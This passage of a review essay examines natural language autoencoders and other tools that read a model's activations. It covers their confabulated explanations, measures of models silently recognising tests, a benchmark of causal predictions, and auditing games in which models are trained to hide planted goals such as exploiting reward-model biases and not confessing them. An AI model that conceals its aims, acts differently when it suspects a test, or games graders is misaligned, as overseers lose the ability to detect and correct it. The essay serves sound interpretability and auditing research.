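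The warm start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE counts all variation in the activations equally, whether or not it matters to the model's output, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text describes 70 per cent of what the model is doing.

### Text that nobody has to understand

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty prevent this in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a less obvious code by paraphrasing the finished explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing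 did get steadily worse during training.

The verbalizer could also cheat by copying the subject model's input, and it does sometimes quote whole sentences. It often can't copy the whole input, because an explanation must be under 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer.

The loss also doesn't require the explanation to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this, and they offer separate evidence that explanations become more informative as the FVE rises. They used five tasks with known answers, such as working out properties of a text from the explanation alone. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks can be used to compare NLAs but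 not to show that an NLA reveals anything the text doesn't.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, is less cautious. Its subtitle describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and it defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. It also warns that explanations can be wrong and advises checking them by other means.

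### Checking the readings by other means

The first of these checks had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

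With a strong enough push, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

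Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push might simply have made words about mice more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation at one token and pushed the activation accordingly. Odd answers were then more common than after a push in a random direction, although the edit didn't change the words "odd" or "even". But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

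Both experiments show that the reconstructor can translate a changed word into a change that the subject model responds to as expected. They don't show that the rest of the explanation is accurate. The explanation for the couplet also contained lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

The NLA was most useful when it led the researchers to something they could check without it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the explanations had mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned any other.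 This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

In another case, a code tool had been rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

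### Suspicions of being tested

Safety researchers want to know when a model recognises a test without saying so, because it might behave differently outside the test. There is no known right answer to check the explanations against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed with them.

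For each conversation, they took explanations at 50 random points in the model's response and counted the conversation as "aware" if a language model judged that any of the 50 showed awareness of a test. More than 5 per cent of conversations counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in ordinary use of Claude.ai.

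The comparison with ordinary use is essential because a conversation counts as showing awareness if any one of 50 explanations suggests a test, so small error rates add up. If each explanation had a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a test, about 22 per cent of conversations would be counted. The low rate on Claude.ai shows that errors are less common than that there. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because 50 points can easily miss the relevant part of a long response.

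The other two changes also had the expected effect. Pushing the model's activations towards "being tested" raised the measure, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic never raised it, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state might represent the artificial style of a prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. For example, one of the realistic rewrites turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty message from someone who had just run the experiment, which removed the exam format along with the impression of an exam. The pushing experiment is harder to dismiss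 because the researchers derived the push from a prompt that said outright that the model was being tested. But a model can represent the topic of testing without believing that it is being tested. The measure counted two of 50 conversations with Anthropic's programming tool as showing awareness of being tested, and both were about designing evaluations.

### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain specific claims that are false. One explanation for the couplet referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt didn't contain. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim the explanations made about the text.

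General claims were right more often than detailed ones. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject as the Joseon dynasty but name a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Most false claims were related to the subject. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to details that recur. That seems sensible, although a verbalizer could make the same wrong guess from several similar activations in a row.

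The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. If true claims help the reconstruction more, further training should gradually remove the false ones, but the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat.

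All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model is doing with the text, and nobody knows how often they are false. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

Results for smaller, open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split explanations into claims and check each one against the source text. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76 and 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it, so an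 unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. It could be a reasonable guess about what comes next, which the warm start teaches the verbalizer to make.

The explanation in one of their examples is plainly false, though. The source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two look a little like "Grizzell", so the activation may have held some trace of the spelling, and the verbalizer may have made up full names from it.

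### The right activation and the right claim

An explanation with many false details can still be specific enough to pick out its activation. Chalnev tested his version by matching each description to one of 1,000 activations, and 95.7 per cent of the matches were correct. He concluded that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, draft, October 2026) reports this result and adds an experiment that separates the ability to pick out an activation from the ability to describe it well.

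Denamganaï distinguishes identification, which means finding the activation that an explanation belongs to, from discrimination, which means telling a true explanation of that activation from a false one that closely resembles it. Denamganaï expected NLAs to be good at identification and poor at discrimination because training rewards them for rebuilding a single activation accurately, not for writing text that rules anything out.

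The experiment used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. For each conversation, Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's explanation as the true account and ran it and eight competing accounts through the reconstructor. The account whose reconstruction was closest in direction to the real activation won. The true account won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations.

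The harder competitors were copies of the true account with one claim changed. In one, a user's question about trademark compliance became one about copyright compliance. The true account beat these copies only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from chance to nearly three in four.

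The size of the changes helps explain the result. The reconstruction starts about 22 degrees from the real activation, and the edits increase this angle by different amounts.

| Change to the explanation | Average increase in the angle |
|---|---|
| One false claim, almost the same wording | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, same claims | 1.78° |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86° |

Changing one word of an explanation moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the total error barely changes. Similarly, someone 22 kilometres north of a town who walks 1.6 kilometres east is still only 22.06 kilometres away. Rewording a true explanation therefore reduces reconstruction accuracy more than making it false while keeping most of the original words.

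Denamganaï also considered whether the pair had developed a private dialect that made the reconstructor bad at interpreting outside edits. That seems unlikely, because when a different model reworded whole explanations without changing their meaning, the median damage was 2.1 per cent of the distance to another conversation's explanation. There may also be some ability to detect truth. Random word swaps changed about as much text as the false claims but didn't reliably make anything false, and they were beaten only about half the time.

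The 60.2 per cent figure may understate discrimination, because the experiment assumes that the verbalizer's own explanation is true. Denamganaï calls this a strong assumption, and it looks doubtful for this NLA. Lek and colleagues found 92.6 per cent of claims unsupported or contradicted in what appears to be the same release, although on different texts. If the original claim was already false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and the reconstructor had nothing to detect.

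The reconstructor is also an odd substitute for a human overseer. Denamganaï argues that it should do at least as well as a person, because it was trained with the verbalizer and its reconstructions are compared with the real activation. But a person who read the word "trademark" in the explanation would easily reject "copyright". The person would have more trouble deciding whether to believe the explanation, and the experiment shows that the reconstruction score helps little with that.

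Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the explanations were true. He changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in the explanations of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and checked whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for only about 2 per cent of them. The method misses some claims that matter. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the real share would still be only about 7 per cent.

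The reconstructions stayed accurate after paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words. The score therefore depends on the general subject and hardly at all on any one detail. Dingeto also found that simple classifiers recovered the gist from the activation much more accurately than specific facts, and concluded that many of the details were never in the activation. The warm start may make this worse, because Claude had access to the texts when it wrote its summaries and was encouraged to quote them. The verbalizer therefore learned to write quotations and names that it often cannot get from the activation.

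### Identifying and describing

Šekrst and Geld give a more general argument against treating a good reconstruction as evidence of a true explanation. They imagine an explanation that first identifies a state by the words it occurs with, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then describes its role, which is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score.

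An intervention would distinguish these versions, because they predict different effects on the output. The reconstruction score is calculated without comparing the explanation with the output. Šekrst and Geld compare an NLA to a witness whose description helps the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

The rabbit and reward experiments look like counterexamples, because changing the description changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new words picked out a different region of activation space, and that the researchers learned what the state does by intervening on the model and observing its output. A false description that led to the same region would have scored just as well. They are right about the score, but someone who edits the explanation, predicts a change in the output and sees that change has tested part of the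 explanation. This test happens after training, and researchers must repeat it for each claim they want to rely on.

The argument is less convincing where it suggests that reconstruction supports the identifying part of an explanation. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" altered the subject of the conversation, not a claim about the model's reasoning, and it barely affected the score. Dingeto's 2 per cent also came mostly from ordinary details of this kind. By contrast, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered a claim about how the model represented its situation, and the reconstruction moved enough to change the answers. How far a word moves the reconstruction seems to be what matters, whichever part of the explanation it belongs to. The score is therefore good evidence for an explanation's general subject but weak evidence for any single detail, whether about the conversation or the model's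 reasoning.

Researchers are advised to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld also argue that researchers can do this for rhymes or faulty training data, but not easily for hidden aims or deliberate deception in a real model, which are the cases the tool is meant for. In Anthropic's auditing experiments, agents use NLAs to find a motive that researchers planted in a model, so the answer is known. A model on its way to release has no planted motive to check against.

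They propose that reports list claims about a state's role separately and label them as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. Reports would also give the known rate of confabulation as a minimum estimate of how often the uncheckable claims are wrong. This assumes that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often as claims about the text, which nobody has shown. The more useful proposal is to automate the method from the rabbit experiment, with software that edits a claim and measures whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support that claim. If it changes, the difference can be used to steer the model and test the claim against its behaviour.

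### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues tried to repair the training itself. They first showed that the usual loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, so that it is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no explanation, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 in the four cases, for an average of 2. If an explanation correctly says that the direction is horizontal, only right and left remain. The same guess then has errors of 0 and 4, which still average 2, so the explanation earns no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

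Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it has to remove with the help of the explanation. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to infer that the original pointed right. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise over a wide range of noise levels.

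Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three open models.

| Subject model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on classification tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
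| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The explanations were about as useful for classifying the texts and contained fewer unsupported claims. Flow-NLA was slightly better at predicting whether Gemma would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly worse for the other two models.

This is an improvement, but at least three-fifths of the claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mostly stopped confabulation from growing during training and did little to remove what the warm start had left. The example with the four directions shows only that the standard loss doesn't reward some true information, so it doesn't explain why the number of false claims should fall. Lek and colleagues accept that their own reward could still encourage unsupported wording. A language model made all the judgments, and differences in how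 Lek and colleagues ran the models make it harder to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

### Training the subject model to be easier to read

Dingeto's repair changes the subject model instead of the verbalizer. He had first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but the verbalizer had only rearranged its sentences, and a separate check showed no improvement.

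He then built small artificial settings, such as stories made by filling in a template, where he knew exactly what each activation could contain. Here the usual training did produce private codes. In all five runs, the verbalizer used false wording that its own reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer relied on the wording much less. Neither Denamganaï nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much sign of such codes in NLAs for real language models, so the codes may be partly a product of the artificial setting. They still show that an explanation can score well while containing false statements.

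Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the subject model while it trains. Each one reads an activation and predicts a piece of information that the developers have chosen, such as whether a certain word is present. The training loss becomes

L = L_language + w × L_predictors

where w sets the importance of the second term. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen information in a form that is easy to read. In the artificial settings, new NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen information correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

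On an ordinary language model, Pythia-160M, the NLA's claims about the chosen information were true only 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with almost never without RECAP. A separate linear classifier, known as a probe, scored true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote explanations so that false claims kept a good reconstruction score, the probe still ranked claims correctly 95 per cent of the time with RECAP, but 51 per cent, or chance, without it. Pythia was slightly worse at predicting text after the extra training, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

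These results support checking an NLA's claims with a probe more than they support the NLA itself. Anyone with a reliable probe could also read the chosen information directly. The method works only for developers who can continue training the subject model and who decide in advance what information it should keep readable. It can make a model's use of a known concept easier to check, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought to include.

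### The vocabulary of the explanations

The verbalizer learns from Claude's summaries how to describe activations. In a July 2026 report, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much these first examples matter. According to Denamganaï, they trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm-start text. One started from ordinary explanations and another from implausible ones.

After training, the FVE was 0.70 for the ordinary version and 0.68 for the implausible one. A language model judged 7.6 per cent of the ordinary version's claims plausible, down from 21 per cent before training, and 0.7 per cent of the implausible version's, up from 0.08 per cent. The two NLAs became slightly more alike, but each kept much of the character of its first examples. The result shows that two very different sets of claims can carry almost the same amount of information about an activation. It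 does not compare a truthful NLA with a false one, because both made mostly implausible claims by the end.

The words in an NLA explanation therefore come largely from the warm start, and are not chosen only for how well they fit the activation. The penalty during training keeps the verbalizer close to that initial wording. When an explanation for Opus 4.6 refers to a "plan" or a "suspicion", this may be partly because a Claude model used those terms when told to imagine what a language model was thinking. Chalnev's warm start was instead based on answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens, but that also teaches the verbalizer to use existing human language.

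Denamganaï also cites Audrey Anurin, who found that the released NLAs largely summarise the text. One model's reconstructor could use explanations written for another model, though this lost 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. If explanations transfer between models that easily, much of their content must be what any competent reader would say about the text, rather than distinctions peculiar to one network.

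Some of those distinctions may not fit into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't put into words, although other tools can detect it. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unaccounted for. That remainder could include alien concepts, names and numbers that didn't fit into 500 tokens, or information in the text that the reconstructor failed to use. Training a larger reconstructor or allowing longer explanations would help separate these possibilities. If the FVE stopped rising well short of 1 under both changes, a limit in the language itself would become a more plausible explanation.

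## Explanations judged by whether they predict behaviour

Researchers can also test whether an explanation predicts the subject model's behaviour, which an NLA's reconstruction score does not measure. Someone reads the explanation and predicts what the model will do when its input changes, and the researchers then run the model on the changed input to check the prediction. This measures what a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues calls counterfactual simulatability. By this standard, a good explanation lets its reader predict the model's behaviour on inputs other than the original one.

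Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, illustrate the idea with a coding error. A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

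One explanation is that the parameter names misled Gemma, because "max" and "min" look like the limits of the output. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b" and no other change, only 1 response in 30 misstated the range. If the surrounding script had caused the error, removing it should have led to fewer errors, but Gemma got the range wrong 93 per cent of the time when it saw the function on its own.

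This kind of explanation covers less than an account of a circuit, since it doesn't identify any of the network's components or describe what they compute. But anyone who can run the model can check it.

### How CHIVE finds and tests explanations

Karvonen and colleagues automated these investigations with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Most of its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The subject model answers each prompt 30 times. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the model's behaviour is. It pursues behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It defines each behaviour with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response puts the top of the function's range near "max".

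The investigator then runs between 5 and 15 experiments to find the cause. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the same yes-or-no question about every response. The change in the share of "yes" answers measures how much the edit affected the behaviour. The investigator writes up the causes it found and the hypotheses it rejected. A separate judge then scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation, and only investigations that average at least 8 go into the evaluation data. The judge and the investigator are both Opus 4.6, so they could miss the same problems.

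An investigation costs about $2, and the causes it finds can be hard to guess. One model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Another model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its written reasoning plausibly gave the show's fame as the reason, but the show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times in 30, so the written reasoning had left out the most important cause.

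### Outcomes as ground truth

Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For example, the write-up of the coding error rejects the hypothesis that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, because Gemma still misstated the range 43 per cent of the time when prompted to look for bugs. But the original rate was 87 per cent, so the prompt halved the errors. The parameter names had a larger effect, but the write-up makes the evidence look clearer than it was.

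The measured effect of an edit is valid whether or not the investigator understood it, so Karvonen and colleagues turn experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and exclude the rest. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because they come from hypotheses the investigator considered worth testing.

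Language models still influence this ground truth. Sonnet labels whether each response shows the behaviour and writes the description of each edit, though without access to the edit's effect. Other filters remove claims that an agent couldn't reproduce, claims whose edits changed several things at once, and claims with no concrete mechanism. Filtering and balancing reduced the 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294.

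The filter for concrete mechanisms limits what CHIVE can reveal about machine concepts. A trivial rewording of the prompt might change the hero of a story from Sarah to Anna, and Karvonen and colleagues don't expect anything a reader could currently state to predict such changes. Their main test therefore mostly covers behaviours whose causes people can already put into words.

### Predictions with and without access to activations

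Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also call an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle up to five times. Each call to the NLA or the SAE covered up to 32 tokens. For each token, the NLA returned an explanation and the SAE returned the labels of the 15 most active features.

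An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. A researcher can ask it about a specific property, such as what language a text is in, instead of relying on an NLA to mention it. But the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, its answer gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

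*Building better activation oracles* describes two more faults in these tools. Their answers are often too vague to be false. An oracle can also use the activations to work out roughly what the text was and then answer from that text, which adds nothing for someone who already has the transcript.

The table shows how well three predictors distinguished true claims about Gemma from false ones, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

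| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With different numbers of calls or tokens, Opus's result differed from its result with the transcript alone by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. The result was the same for a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, and for the unfiltered claims about Gemma.

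The researchers had no obvious reason to want this outcome. Karvonen is the first author of a leading paper on activation oracles, and Karvonen's three co-authors on the CHIVE paper also worked on Anthropic's NLAs.

### Why the tools didn't help

The outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA explanations for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three (0.6 per cent). Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

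Access to the NLA changed the predictor's answer on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". The predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

Two examples suggest why. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim being tested was that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change the recommendation. The NLA explanations contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor concluded, correctly, that the addition would make no difference. In the second, a tabloid headline said that a television star "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote about the star's secret charity work. The explanation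 at the word "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor concluded that replacing "Crew" with "Fans" wouldn't matter, but the replacement removed the charity story. The predictor had inferred that the word didn't contribute to the charity story because the explanation didn't mention any such connection.

Activations at a few points may not contain causal relationships, in which case researchers would have to study the network's weights or circuits. Or the activations may contain these relationships, but current tools fail to reveal them. CHIVE can't distinguish these possibilities because Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations. Doing so would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor was supposed to predict.

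The test also favours predictions made from the transcript, because a cause that an investigator can find by editing the prompt is usually visible in the prompt. A careful reader therefore has most of the relevant facts. An AUROC of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much higher any tool could score, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the model.

In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues name two further differences between CHIVE and how Anthropic uses these tools. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories, while safety audits examine more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations. Audits also often include claims about what a model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions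 bypass as a legitimate strategy", with no reference to an edit.

But claims about beliefs often imply a prediction. The model's belief that the bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back without it. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an intervention confirms them. They add that most published audits don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so we can't tell how much the tools contributed.

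### The tools as a source of hypotheses

A defender of NLAs could reply that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for experiments to choose between. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the unexpected Russian responses and the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for their five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the cause reported in the NLA paper was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time.

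This suggests that the tool wasn't needed to come up with these ideas, although the test somewhat favoured the guessers. The people who described the behaviours already knew the causes and may have chosen revealing details. Researchers had also reported the planned rhyme in an earlier Claude model, so the guessers might have known about it. When the right answer is third on a list, an investigator still has to decide what to check first, and an NLA whose explanations keep mentioning Russian could save time at that stage.

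### Auditing games

Activation-reading tools have done better in auditing games. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or quirk, and an auditor tries to find it without knowing what it is. The researchers measure a tool's uplift, the difference it makes to the auditor's success rate.

Anthropic's game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation to get high scores from reward models, which rate responses during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models.

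The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. Anthropic reports that the agent won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA but no training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

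That is a real improvement, although the agent still failed in more than five runs out of six. It is also hard to know how well the method would work on an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs from a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the trained model, so its verbalizer had already learned about the fictional study. Its mentions of reward-model bias may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. Either way the auditor gets a useful lead, but a successful run doesn't prove that the explanation described the activation accurately.

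Searching the training data sometimes worked better. When the agent could search only the first-stage documents, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help further. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools on a much wider range of models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of always flattering the user. They taught each behaviour through documents describing it or through example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run.

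Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations. Their average effect on the agent's success rate depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating answers that don't confess | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers that don't confess | +0.9 points |
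| Documents | The same, with confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | The same, with confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

In *AuditBench*, such tools on average helped noticeably with only one of these four kinds of model, though Karvonen and colleagues cite it as evidence that they clearly help in auditing games. The best tool raised the success rate from 35.5 to 58 per cent without using activations. It had another language model write varied openings for the subject model to continue as plain text.

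The agents also had trouble using good evidence. One model wrote code that passed only the specific tests it expected. SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can therefore find relevant evidence without improving the agent's results, which may also partly explain CHIVE's negative result.

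### How both findings can hold

In an auditing game, the answer the auditor is looking for doesn't appear in the conversation. A model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it may still represent the word in its activations as it starts to respond. Karvonen and colleagues note that an auditor can win by listing the concepts active at that point and picking out the ones that aren't in the prompt. The mentions of reward-model bias stood out in the same way, because a request for a recipe gives no reason to expect them.

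That strategy doesn't work for the error in `randomNum`. An NLA explanation that mentions a random integer between "min" and "max" describes what the predictor can already see in the code. The predictor needs to know whether those names caused the error, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. The tools can therefore be useful for detecting unexpected content but poor at showing which of several visible things caused a behaviour. Anthropic's game also provides some evidence for this. The NLA helped agents connect the odd habits to reward models, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

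The way researchers plant a behaviour may also make the games too easy. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 small models whose hidden or unnatural behaviours came from seven training techniques. The technique strongly affected how easily activation oracles and other tools could reveal a behaviour, even after the researchers controlled for how much each model showed it. Techniques closer to normal training often produced models that were harder to interpret.

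Unlike most of CHIVE's causes, a dangerous motive that arose during ordinary training might not be visible in the prompt. It might also not leave as obvious a trace as a planted goal. The games give some reason to look for such a motive with these tools, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has none.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

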